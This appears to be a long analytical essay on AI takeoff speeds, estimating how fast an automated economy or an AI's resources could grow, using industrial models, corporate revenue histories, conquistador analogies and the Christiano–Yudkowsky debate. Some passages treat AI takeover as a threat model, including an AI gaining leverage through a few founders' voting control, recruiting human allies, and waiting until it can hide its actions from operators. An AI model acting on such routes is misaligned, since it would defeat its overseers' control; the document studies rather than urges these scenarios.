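Here x lists the output of every industry. A·x is the part that industries use up, such as the coal in steelmaking. W·x replaces worn-out plant, and g·B·x is the new plant needed for growth. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if nobody consumes anything. Binder's first instalment adds further costs one at a time, with factories running day and night except for realistic downtime.

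| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computers in place of workers | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Costlier mining and a move away from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Waiting for buildings and equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

As ores get poorer, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, but all the metal mines together would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Power is a bigger problem. Building enough plant for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. If solar panels with four hours of battery storage replaced all fossil fuels, the growth rate in the first row would fall from 0.79 to 0.45, a doubling time of 18 months. Even that is optimistic,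 because Binder agreed with a reader on LessWrong that four hours of storage is not enough.

The tables are good evidence of how much equipment American industry needs, but weaker evidence about an economy without workers or shops, which has never existed. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output today and would make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy. In Binder's model of the transition between the two, electricity output takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. A doubling time of one year applies only after several years of rebuilding.

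Factories designed for robots could grow faster. In the third instalment, Binder removes offices and payroll departments, replaces durable machines with cheap ones that wear out sooner, and brings back old production methods. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel, which is an advantage when robots are cheap. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months. Shulman also expects output to double every few months, according to an AI-generated abstract of Wiblin and Harris's interview with him for 80,000 Hours. Binder is more confident about removing the offices than about using cheap machines, whose feasibility depends on engineering that nobody has done.

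### Why growth might speed up

If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Forethought estimates how soon this would happen using *learning curves*, which relate a product's cost to how much of it industry has made. Costs have halved after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware industries, 1 to 10 in chemicals and 2 to 10 in energy. Halving took 3 doublings in the economy as a whole and only 0.2 in computer chips. Forethought concludes that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

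If the growth rate doubles after every n doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before. This is superexponential growth with p = 1 + 1/n. If the initial doubling time is one year, n has a large effect.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time until a doubling takes one month | Increase in robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 years | 12-fold |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 1,700-fold |
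| 5 | 7.1 years | 250,000-fold |

The learning curves are measured, but applying them to self-building robots is an analogy. The only figure for robots, one doubling, is from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data. The figures for chips and the whole economy relate cost to research spending, so Forethought has to assume that research doubles whenever the number of robots does. Past industries also had years to test each design before the next doubling. AI could reduce the time spent thinking, but testing whether a bearing lasts a year may still take most of a year.

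Cheaper robots alone would also do little to speed up growth. In Binder's model, making robots and computers free raises the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85. For growth to double, the cost of machine tools, buildings and power stations would have to fall as well, and Forethought acknowledges that the slowest of these could hold back the rest.

Forethought also checks whether growth would reach the Earth's limits before doubling times became very short. Industry had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. If each used 100 watts, like a human body, 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run 100 trillion of them, a billion times as many. Extending the learning curves that far would cut the doubling time from a year to a few days if costs halved with every five doublings of cumulative production, or to a few hours if they halved with every three. If they halved with every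 doubling, the doubling time would fall to a thirtieth of a second, which is implausibly short and shows that the curves should not be extended that far.

Starting from humanoid robots exaggerates the room for learning, because they are rare today. Industry as a whole could double only about ten times on the same sunlight. Those ten doublings would cut a one-year doubling time to about five weeks if costs halved every three doublings, and to three months if they halved every five.

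### Flies, rats and thin solar panels

Small things are generally quicker to build than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their mass and can take in materials faster. Forethought's third stage is therefore *nanotechnology*, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Forethought estimates how fast robots could multiply by looking at how fast living things do. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains and can grow from egg to adult in a week, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. A pair could become about 200 adults in eight days, roughly a doubling a day. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, can double in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that robots could eventually double in days or weeks.

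The animals show that complex things with brains can multiply this quickly. But a fruit fly finds its food ready-made, while machines would have to mine and smelt their materials and build their own power supply. The animals' growth rates are also not a firm upper limit for machines. A LessWrong reader questioned why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, and a superhuman engineer might well do better.

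Binder's fourth instalment offers better evidence because it calculates how quickly a power supply could reproduce itself. With today's technology, solar power takes about 1.6 years to generate the energy that goes into its equipment and supply chain, so an all-solar economy could not double in much less than 13 months. Binder then designs a panel that is more like a sheet of agricultural plastic and lasts one year instead of twenty-five. Including storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, this system generates the energy used to make it in about ten days. The shortest doubling time is about 16 days once the factories that make the system and the delays in building them are included. Long waits for transport could stretch this to a month.

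This supports Forethought's "weeks", although it depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. The limit also applies only to the power supply, and robots and chips need longer supply chains that may be slower to reproduce. Very small machines would have the same problem if they had to store power overnight and send it across a country. Binder cannot rule out that they could double in several days if they did all their work where the sunlight fell.

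### Starting from the factories of 2026

Robot production is growing quickly only for types that are still made in small numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and 81,000 four-legged robots, with output doubling every ten months. Factories made about 570,000 robotic arms, which do most industrial robot work today, but their output takes eight years to double. Most humanoids are bought for research or marketing, so their growth rate is a poor guide to demand for humanoids that do useful work.

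The part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if humanoid makers bought all of it. Most other parts, such as cameras and batteries, are plentiful.

Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for humanoid robots surges at the end of 2027 because the robots can by then do most manual jobs. They consider an output of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, which would mean output doubling about every seven months from 2025. They assume that people run the factories, and they leave out any help from robots. Output of a new product can grow this fast because its makers can draw motors, steel and workers from much larger industries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take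 about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

War provides the best precedent for a sudden rise in demand. American output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year once it had mobilised. Even with government money, synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry. An AI with a large fortune could match a government's spending on one product, but it could not order car makers to build planes.

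Data centres often take two or three years to build, longer than the fastest factories. Hundreds of those planned in the United States would each draw more than 300 megawatts, and many would draw over a gigawatt, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*. Electricity companies have never had to supply such large customers so quickly, and they are short of equipment and workers.

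The delay before a factory starts working matters more as machines become more productive. If a factory takes a year to start working and then pays for itself in a year, the doubling time is about 15 months. If it pays for itself in five weeks, the doubling time is still almost five months, compared with 25 days if there were no wait. To grow faster than this, an AI would have to spend money on quicker construction, even if the factory then produced less.

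Another LessWrong reader argued that the most advanced chip factories could delay the whole expansion, because they are very complex and have long lead times. Binder replied that chips account for a small share of the factories and equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could build extra chip capacity early. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise treat physical bottlenecks in production as an open question.

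Binder also assumes, in the fastest figures, that AI removes all the time spent on permits. These figures include the months needed to make a turbine or a transformer, but not the years a buyer may wait because others ordered first. An AI placing an order today would have to join the queue or pay someone ahead of it to give up a place.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that regulation would slow the expansion but probably not stop it, because automated industry could move to whichever country allowed it. A reader who introduced Forethought's podcast with him objected that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does little to establish how likely it is. Moving abroad would also be slow for an AI that had already built its factories. If their capacity could double every year, a two-year wait for a permit or a grid connection would leave it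 at a quarter of what it could have been.

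## What fast-rising founders and companies show

The doubling times for automated factories come from models of an industry that nobody has built. The histories of founders and their companies show real growth, including the delays caused by permits, queues and mistakes. Some founders began with very little and controlled vast resources within a decade or two. An AI at least as able as they were, and much faster, might do the same in less time.

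In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo makes this kind of argument from military history, using cases of Europeans who gained power over much larger societies within a few years. The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* is more cautious because it compares earlier business tycoons with the people who run AI companies, not with the AI systems.

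One founder's fast rise shows that real laws and markets permit growth at that speed. It is weaker evidence of how fast an AI would probably grow, because many other founders worked under the same laws and their companies stayed small.

### Four fortunes

Forbes magazine's yearly estimates roughly track the wealth of living founders. For John D. Rockefeller, the table starts with the face value of his shares when he and his partners incorporated Standard Oil in 1870 and ends with the usual estimate of his fortune in 1913.

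| Founder | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| John D. Rockefeller | $270,000 (1870) | $900 million (1913) | 3.7 years |
| Jeff Bezos | $10.1 billion (1999) | $112 billion (2018) | 5.5 years |
| Jeff Bezos | $1.5 billion (2002) | $112 billion (2018) | 2.6 years |
| Mark Zuckerberg | $1.5 billion (2008) | $71 billion (2018) | 1.8 years |
| Elon Musk | $2 billion (2012) | $24.6 billion (2020) | 2.2 years |
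| Elon Musk | $24.6 billion (2020) | $151 billion (2021) | 4.6 months |

Over periods of eight years or more, none of these fortunes doubled as fast as money in the Medallion fund, which doubled every 17 months before fees. The two rows for Bezos differ only in their starting date. Starting in 2002 instead of 1999 halves the doubling time, because the dot-com boom had made Amazon's shares very expensive in 1999 and they had collapsed by 2002.

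Starting near zero has an even larger effect on the calculated doubling time. Zuckerberg launched Facebook in February 2004, about 49 months before Forbes first listed him as a billionaire. His fortune doubled every 2.4 months if he started with $1,000, or every 3.5 months if he started with $100,000. Neither figure means much, because his main assets in 2004 were an idea and the ability to program, which nobody had priced. The first doublings of a founder's fortune mostly show how quickly investors came to believe in the company.

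Belief also explains Musk's extraordinary year. If a company's value V is its revenue R times some multiple m that investors are willing to pay, then

growth rate of V = growth rate of m + growth rate of R

Musk's fortune, most of it in Tesla shares, grew sixfold between the 2020 and 2021 Forbes billionaires lists, but Tesla delivered only about 36% more cars in 2020 than in 2019. Most of the gain therefore came from a rise in Tesla's share price. An AI that owned such shares could borrow against them or sell some, but it would not have six times as many factories, and selling a large stake quickly would push the price down.

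Money is also an incomplete measure of power. The Economist ranked the five leading people in each of 11 waves of new technology in America over the past 150 years. It based the ranking on the revenue, workforce and market value of their companies at their peak, their personal wealth, and its own judgement of how firmly they controlled the company. Henry Ford ranks first, even though The Economist estimates that Rockefeller had a larger fortune, worth about 1.5% of American GDP. Ford's company employed about 0.15% of all Americans in 1925, and his family owned all of it after 1919. Bezos ranks fourth, Musk eighth and Zuckerberg eleventh.

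The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI work all rank in the bottom half, partly because AI companies employ few people. The ranking may understate their power, since copies of a model do work that earlier tycoons needed employees for. It is also partly subjective, and the data on the early tycoons are poor.

### The revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies are a closer comparison than oil or cars because they sell the work of AI systems. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the end of 2024, according to the investment firm InterCapital. It was over $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to an unnamed source cited by Cyprus Mail (2026). It doubled about six times in those 19 months, or once every 3.2 months.

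Anthropic has since filed accounts to list its shares, so we can check the unnamed person's July figure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Four times that is $67.8 billion, so the July figure was about right. The quarterly accounts are unaudited, but they are better evidence than a run rate, which is typically based on a single month's sales (Willison, 2026).

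| Measure | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | 2023 to 2025 | $41 million to $4.59 billion | 3.5 months |
| Run rate | End of 2024 to July 2026 | $1 billion to $65 billion | 3.2 months |
| Run rate | End of 2025 to July 2026 | $9 billion to $65 billion | 2.5 months |
| Quarterly revenue | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | $1.38 billion to $16.96 billion | 3.3 months |
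| Quarterly revenue | Second to third quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion | 5.4 months |
| Run rate | July to October 2026 | $65 billion to $80 billion | 10 months |

The yearly figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and the research firm Sacra estimated the October run rate. The doubling time is a little over three months when measured over any period of a year or more, but five to ten months when measured over the latest quarter.

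The slowdown has only returned growth to its pace of late 2025. Revenue was $2.04 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 (the year's total minus the first three quarters) and $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Revenue therefore grew by 48%, 132%, 144% and 47% in the last four quarters. The two exceptional quarters in the middle account for much of the 3.3-month figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the weak third quarter of 2026 to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and expects that growth picked up again in the fourth.

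Growth at the earlier pace could not have lasted long. World output last year was $118 trillion, according to World Bank data cited in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A run rate of $65 billion that kept doubling every 3.2 months would exceed that in under three years.

Limited chip supply caused part of the slowdown. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing power booked years ahead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts also cost the company about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%, so price cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown.

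Anthropic also has to keep replacing the models it sells. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026), and many customers have no long-term contract. In the basic growth model, a trained AI model is capital with a very high rate of loss, d. An AI company's revenue might fall within months if it stopped spending on new models, whereas Rockefeller's refineries could keep earning for years.

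OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially, so its figures come from press reports. Its revenue rose by about 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $10 billion, a rate that would double it every five months, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). By the end of November, growth had stalled. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* puts annualised revenue at $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, and attributes the stall largely to the poor reception of the company's newest model, GPT-6.2.

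Investors briefly believed that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that they started from an August estimate of $40 billion and added the 70% growth OpenAI had reported to them. But OpenAI calculates annualised revenue differently from Anthropic, and the investors had applied a growth rate based on one definition to a total based on another, which overstated revenue by $20 billion.

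### The founders nobody lists

Any list of fast-growing companies leaves out those that tried to grow fast and failed. Suppose a million founders start with equal fortunes, and each year every fortune either doubles or halves with equal probability. After ten years, about 1,000 founders will have doubled their money every year. They will look exceptionally skilled, although their results came entirely from chance. The median founder will have exactly the starting amount.

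An AI would not escape this problem by running a thousand ventures with a thousand copies, because it would pay for the failures as well as the successes. In the example, someone with an equal stake in all million fortunes gains 25% a year and doubles their money every 3.1 years, while the luckiest founders double theirs every year. The relevant growth rate for an AI that spreads its money is the average over all ventures, including the failures. The founders' table omits that average.

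Studies of ordinary companies give some idea of how unusual the fastest-growing ones are. Gibrat's law, an old rule in economics that a company's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size, is only roughly true. In 1996 the physicist Eugene Stanley and colleagues found that yearly growth rates vary less among large American manufacturers than among small ones. Their result implies that growth rates are spread about a third as widely among companies with a thousand times the sales. Very fast growth and very fast decline are therefore both rarer among large companies.

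Fast growth also seldom lasts. The economists Louis Chan, Jason Karceski and Josef Lakonishok reported in 2003 that long-term growth in American companies' earnings persisted no more than would be expected by chance. A company that has just had five excellent years is unlikely to have five more. Some companies' fast growth ends abruptly, as it did when courts stopped Standard Oil, regulators stopped Ant Group and frightened customers withdrew their money from FTX.

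Anthropic's revenue growth is extreme even among famous technology companies. In the quarter before each company went public, Google's revenue rose 7% and Facebook's fell 6%, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Bid Makes More Sense Now*. At 7% a quarter, revenue doubles in about two and a half years.

Anthropic is an exception to the usual pattern. Its revenue grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025, so its growth sped up while the company became a hundred times larger. This is one company, chosen because it grew, and its growth slowed in the latest quarter. But the statistics on ordinary companies come from businesses that had to hire people as they expanded, so they may underestimate how fast a business can grow when its product does much of the work.

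### Money the founders did not earn

None of these companies grew by reinvesting profits alone, and Anthropic has hardly had any profits. From the start of 2023 to the end of September 2026, it had about $38 billion in revenue, and its operating costs were about $13 billion higher. But Mowshowitz calculates that before its listing it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. The listing and a private sale of shares then raised another $104.8 billion after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

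In the growth equation, this money is a separate term:

dK/dt = g·K + F

F is money from outside. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's business generated $3.9 billion in cash flow, while investors put in $95 billion over two rounds, about 24 times as much.

Founders normally give up some control when their company sells new shares. Suppose a founder owns all of a company that doubles in value every year, and the company sells new shares each year, cutting the founder's percentage stake by a fifth each time. After five years the company is worth 32 times as much, but the founder owns only about a third of it. The founder's fortune has grown 10.5-fold, doubling about every 18 months instead of every 12.

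Special shares can let founders keep control of shareholder votes after selling most of their stock. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single "Class F" share, held by a company the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Each founder's ordinary stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, according to the Reuters estimates in Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. The company was worth $1.5 trillion at that price, so the seven together own about 9% of it. They may sell or give away 98% of their stock before losing their say in the Class F share, so they could keep those votes while owning about 0.2% of the company.

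The founders' control has limits. An independent trust elects most of the directors, and Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust only if they act together. Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases of about $900 billion, mostly for computing power, and about half of that falls due by 2030. The founders direct far more than they own, but the company is already bound by contract in how it spends much of its future income.

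An AI could benefit from the same arrangement without owning a share. Four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes on ordinary matters. In a company with this structure, an adviser needs the trust of only a few people to influence decisions about more than a trillion dollars of other people's capital.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The conquerors in Kokotajlo's cases also gained power mainly by taking control of what others had built. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and he took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city that was already thinking of rebelling against them. By the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. If we count the allies as part of his force, it doubled about every three months, the same pace as Anthropic's revenue.

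Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor and later took over the state. Afonso de Albuquerque seized important trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal at about the same time. Kokotajlo uses conquests like these to argue against a model of takeover he considers simplistic, in which a group must first become stronger than everyone else combined. In his view, somewhat better technology and a better grasp of strategy and diplomacy let small groups play larger ones against each other. An AI with similar advantages might become very powerful without first outgrowing the world economy.

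One objection is that the Spanish owed much of their success in Mexico to smallpox, which killed enormous numbers of people during the war and left the Aztec chain of command in ruins. Kokotajlo replies that disease gave Europeans no such help in Asia, where Afonso still succeeded. This reply is weaker than it seems, because Afonso mostly captured ports and did not conquer whole civilisations. The case without an epidemic is therefore also the one with the smallest gain.

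Counting Cortés's allies as his own resources exaggerates what he controlled in 1521. Almost everyone who fought on his side was local, and the Tlaxcalans had their own leaders and their own reasons to destroy Tenochtitlan. He controlled more later, when the Spanish broke their treaties and made themselves rulers of the whole region. The episode supports Kokotajlo's point that allies can help a small group gain power, but an AI's human allies could know this history and demand better guarantees.

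The conquerors started with ships, steel, guns and horses that European industry had produced, and reinforcements could cross the ocean to join them. Afonso was an officer of the Portuguese crown with a royal fleet. The conquerors therefore resemble an AI backed by a powerful company more than an AI with only a bank account.

The well-known conquests are also selected for success. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Pizarro's first two expeditions turned back, and he did not keep his power for long, because Spanish rivals assassinated him in 1541. Kokotajlo said in his talk that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion. The cases refute the claim that a small group can never take over a large society, but they don't show how likely such a takeover is.

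### What an AI has and a founder lacks, and the reverse

A founder must find, hire and train people, while an AI can run a thousand more copies of itself as soon as it has the chips. Anthropic's growth shows how much this helps. In the year to September 2026, its trailing twelve-month revenue rose by about 1,200% and its workforce by about 170%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Revenue doubled every 3.2 months and staff every 8.4 months. Claude also wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

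An AI needs no salary, but the saving is small compared with how fast a company like Anthropic has grown. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) values the shares and options of Anthropic's employees at nearly $250 billion at the offer price, about a sixth of the company. If the other owners had kept all of that, they would have been about 20% richer, which is a quarter of one doubling, or less than a month's growth at the company's recent annual rate. An AI also has running costs. Computing made up more than half of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026.

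An AI that works without rest could work about twice as many hours as a founder who already works 80 hours a week. Faster thinking could add much more in research or programming, but it adds little when the next step is waiting for a customer to decide or for chips to arrive.

Founders have advantages that are harder to measure. They can own shares, sign contracts and sue people who break them. They can offer employees part of the company, and some employees will work very hard for a person they believe in. Investors can judge founders by their earlier careers and hold them responsible later. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, and 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An unknown AI with the same skills would have neither those investors nor those sales channels.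 AI agents with a few hundred dollars have so far struggled to find a single customer.

Companies also grow by selling more to customers who already trust them. Anthropic's customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much with it, which accounts for most of its growth. An AI starting alone would have to win its first customers before it could grow this way. It could hire a human founder to supply the legal standing and reputation, but that person could then take the company from it.

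An AI that already works inside a successful company has all these things from the start. Anthropic's revenue doubled every three months or so partly because its customers pay for copies of Claude that work all night. Shortening that doubling time further because an AI can copy itself and work all night would count those advantages twice.

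## How the starting point changes the rate

Two AIs with the same skills could grow their resources at different rates if one starts inside a successful company and the other starts with a small account. The rate depends on three starting conditions: how much money the AI has, how far its abilities exceed those of other systems, and how much the economy has already sped up because of weaker AI. People who study takeoff have argued most about the last condition, because it affects whether everyone else would have years of warning or almost none.

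### A lead in money and a lead in ability

An AI that starts with a thousand times as much money as another needs only about ten fewer doublings to reach the same amount. Its early doublings can also be faster, because it can pay its fixed costs from the first day and use the chips, customers and contracts its company already has. This advantage shrinks as the poorer AI grows and acquires the same things.

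An AI that is more capable than its rivals can grow its resources faster for as long as its lead lasts. An AI trading a single stock could raise its maximum profit eightfold if its forecasts were twice as good. But an AI that is only slightly better than its rivals will earn about as much as they do, because customers can get nearly the same work elsewhere.

Small differences in ability can sometimes have large effects. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that wants to act against its operators' wishes. If it can hide only 95% of what it does, its operators will notice, so it has a reason to wait. Once it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason, and its resources could start growing much faster.

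### What counts as a slow takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, Bostrom's slow takeoffs last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. These categories don't specify what marks the end of a takeoff.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. In a slow takeoff, output would also double over eight years before it first doubled within two years.

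| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 22 years (the pace of 2026) | 3.2% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A takeoff that is slow by this test could still go from ordinary growth to yearly doublings within a decade, which Bostrom would call moderate. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

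Christiano's test measures how abruptly growth speeds up. In the equation dK/dt = a·K^p, the doubling just before a one-year doubling takes 2^(p−1) years, which is 1.4 years if p is 1.5, two years if p is 2, and four years if p is 3. Smooth growth therefore counts as a slow takeoff for any p up to 3. In Epoch AI's and Erdil's models of accelerating growth, p is about 1.5, well within that range. A fast takeoff needs p above 3 or a sudden change in what drives growth.

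Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for changes as abrupt as a fast takeoff, though on a longer time scale. He looked for periods when output doubled in n years without having doubled earlier in 4n years or less, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It probably also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, with no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. The Industrial Revolution does not meet this test because growth had sped up gradually enough beforehand.

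The data for these early periods are poor. They combine population estimates with an assumption that output per person hardly changed, so they mostly show when population growth sped up. Christiano had thought that a fast takeoff by his definition would be more abrupt than anything in history. He accepted that this was wrong, but expects better data to make the two jumps look smaller.

### Why weaker AI might speed up growth first

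Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a weaker version of a technology is easier to build and usually has almost as large an effect. He thinks this has been true of most technologies, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. AI that can raise world growth to 50% a year should therefore arrive before AI that can raise it to 100%, probably some years before. By the time the stronger system appears, investors would already be spending heavily on chips and factories.

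He makes a similar argument about money. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, another company could have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform the world, then collected six months of enormous profits. If so, the most capable AI will probably start inside a rich company and have only a small lead over other systems.

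A fast-growing economy would help a new AI in some ways, but it would also make the AI's capital take longer to match world output. Suppose an AI starts with $1 million and doubles its capital every year. World output is $118 trillion, so the AI's capital has to double about 27 times relative to world output before the two are equal. If world output grows by 3% a year, this takes 28 years. If world output doubles every four years, it takes 36 years, and if world output doubles every year, the AI never catches up.

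But the AI's own doubling time would probably be shorter in the faster economy, where it could buy robots from large factories and sell to customers used to dealing with AI. With world output doubling every four years, the AI would need a doubling time of about ten months, instead of twelve, to catch up in 28 years. That is a small improvement, so a slow takeoff could easily make a new system's rise faster. However, other AI systems would have the same advantages.

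### Yudkowsky's reply

In a September 2021 reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky said he expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until one system suddenly overtakes everything. He argued that weaker AI would have little effect on output because laws and habits, rather than a lack of ideas, hold back much of the economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it. Similarly, an AI that could build houses would still need permission to build them. Only an AI strong enough to ignore such rules would avoid these delays, and by then it would be too late for anyone to respond.

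Christiano replied that this would require every country to restrict factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment, which he thought unlikely. Binder's argument that automated industry could move abroad supports him, but world output would grow only once the new factories were working.

Yudkowsky also thinks important inventions often come from outside the areas that get most of the money. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny part of the world's spending on developing transport. He estimates that about 15 people built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, although they used a large company's chips. A breakthrough of this kind could give an AI a large lead in ability without much money.

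Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most sharply about what human evolution shows. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have never built a spacecraft, so a modest biological change seems to have made an enormous difference. Christiano considers this the best argument for a fast takeoff, but a weak one. Evolution didn't select chimpanzees for economic usefulness, whereas companies do train AI to be useful, so useful abilities should appear in AI earlier and more gradually. Yudkowsky replies that, regardless of what evolution selected for, humans prove that a small change in design can produce very general ability. He is right that such a jump is possible, but a single case doesn't show how likely it is in AI.

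He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron releases an average of 0.999 further neutrons but keeps growing if the average is 1.001. A slightly stronger system can therefore behave completely differently from a slightly weaker one.

Above that threshold, the reaction's growth rate depends on the length of each cycle. At 1.001, a doubling takes 693 cycles, which is 69 seconds if a cycle lasts a tenth of a second and 58 years if it lasts a month. An AI that can improve its own software in minutes could therefore speed up almost as suddenly as Yudkowsky fears, but one that must wait for chips or customers in each cycle would speed up much more slowly, at least until it improves the cycle itself.

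### When AI output overtakes human output

Christiano later worked out how a slow takeoff could happen even if AI had hardly any effect on the economy until late. Suppose AI can fully replace people, so total output is AI output plus human output. Human output stays at 100 units a year, and AI output triples every year from almost nothing.

The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output reaches 100. Over the next year, AI output rises to 300 and total output rises from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 100/81, or about 1.2, so total output almost doubled in those four years, from 101.2 to 200. If human output also grows by 3% a year, total output grows about 2.2-fold in the same period. The takeoff is then slow by Christiano's definition, even though AI made up about 1% of output at the start of those four years.

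The result depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. The table again keeps human output at 100.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output in the four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200 | 2.9-fold |
| 3-fold | 100 | 2.0-fold |
| 4-fold | 50 | 1.5-fold |
| 10-fold | 12.5 | 1.1-fold |

If human output grows by 3% a year, the boundary between slow and fast takeoff is about 3.2-fold annual growth in AI output. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Both trends are so close to the boundary that a small change in either could decide which kind of takeoff occurs. Christiano used to put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%. He later raised it to 40–50%, but by then almost all of that probability was on cases close to the boundary.

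The example assumes that AI and people work separately. In practice, AI also makes people more productive, so total output is larger than the two would produce separately and starts to rise earlier. If AI still needs people for some tasks, the later doublings also take longer. Both effects favour a slow takeoff. Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that people would remain useful enough on long tasks to make the takeoff clearly slow for that reason alone. A critic replied that this effect could be ignored because AI working alone would have such large advantages over teams that included people.

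### A new kind of AI that needs little research

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks extrapolating from today's AI companies is a mistake because their models are the wrong kind of AI. Large language models, the systems behind Claude and ChatGPT, get most of their ability from imitating human text. Byrnes expects someone to discover a different learning method, closer to the one in the human brain, that would make AI much better at working things out for itself.

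Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. Its learning method must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building it fit into a small genome that differs little from a chimpanzee's. Without any change to that design, people invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that getting the new method to do anything impressive will take most of the work, and that going from there to abilities far beyond any person's may take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, the scenario AI 2027 puts a similar step at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the step he describes to take at most two calendar years, and possibly no time if one training run covers all of it.

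Byrnes also expects the new AI to need very little hardware, perhaps just the graphics chip in one gaming computer. Tens of thousands of people or groups could then afford to train one. This would be the opposite of Christiano's picture, because an AI with a very large lead in ability could start almost anywhere, with little money, in an economy still growing at its usual pace.

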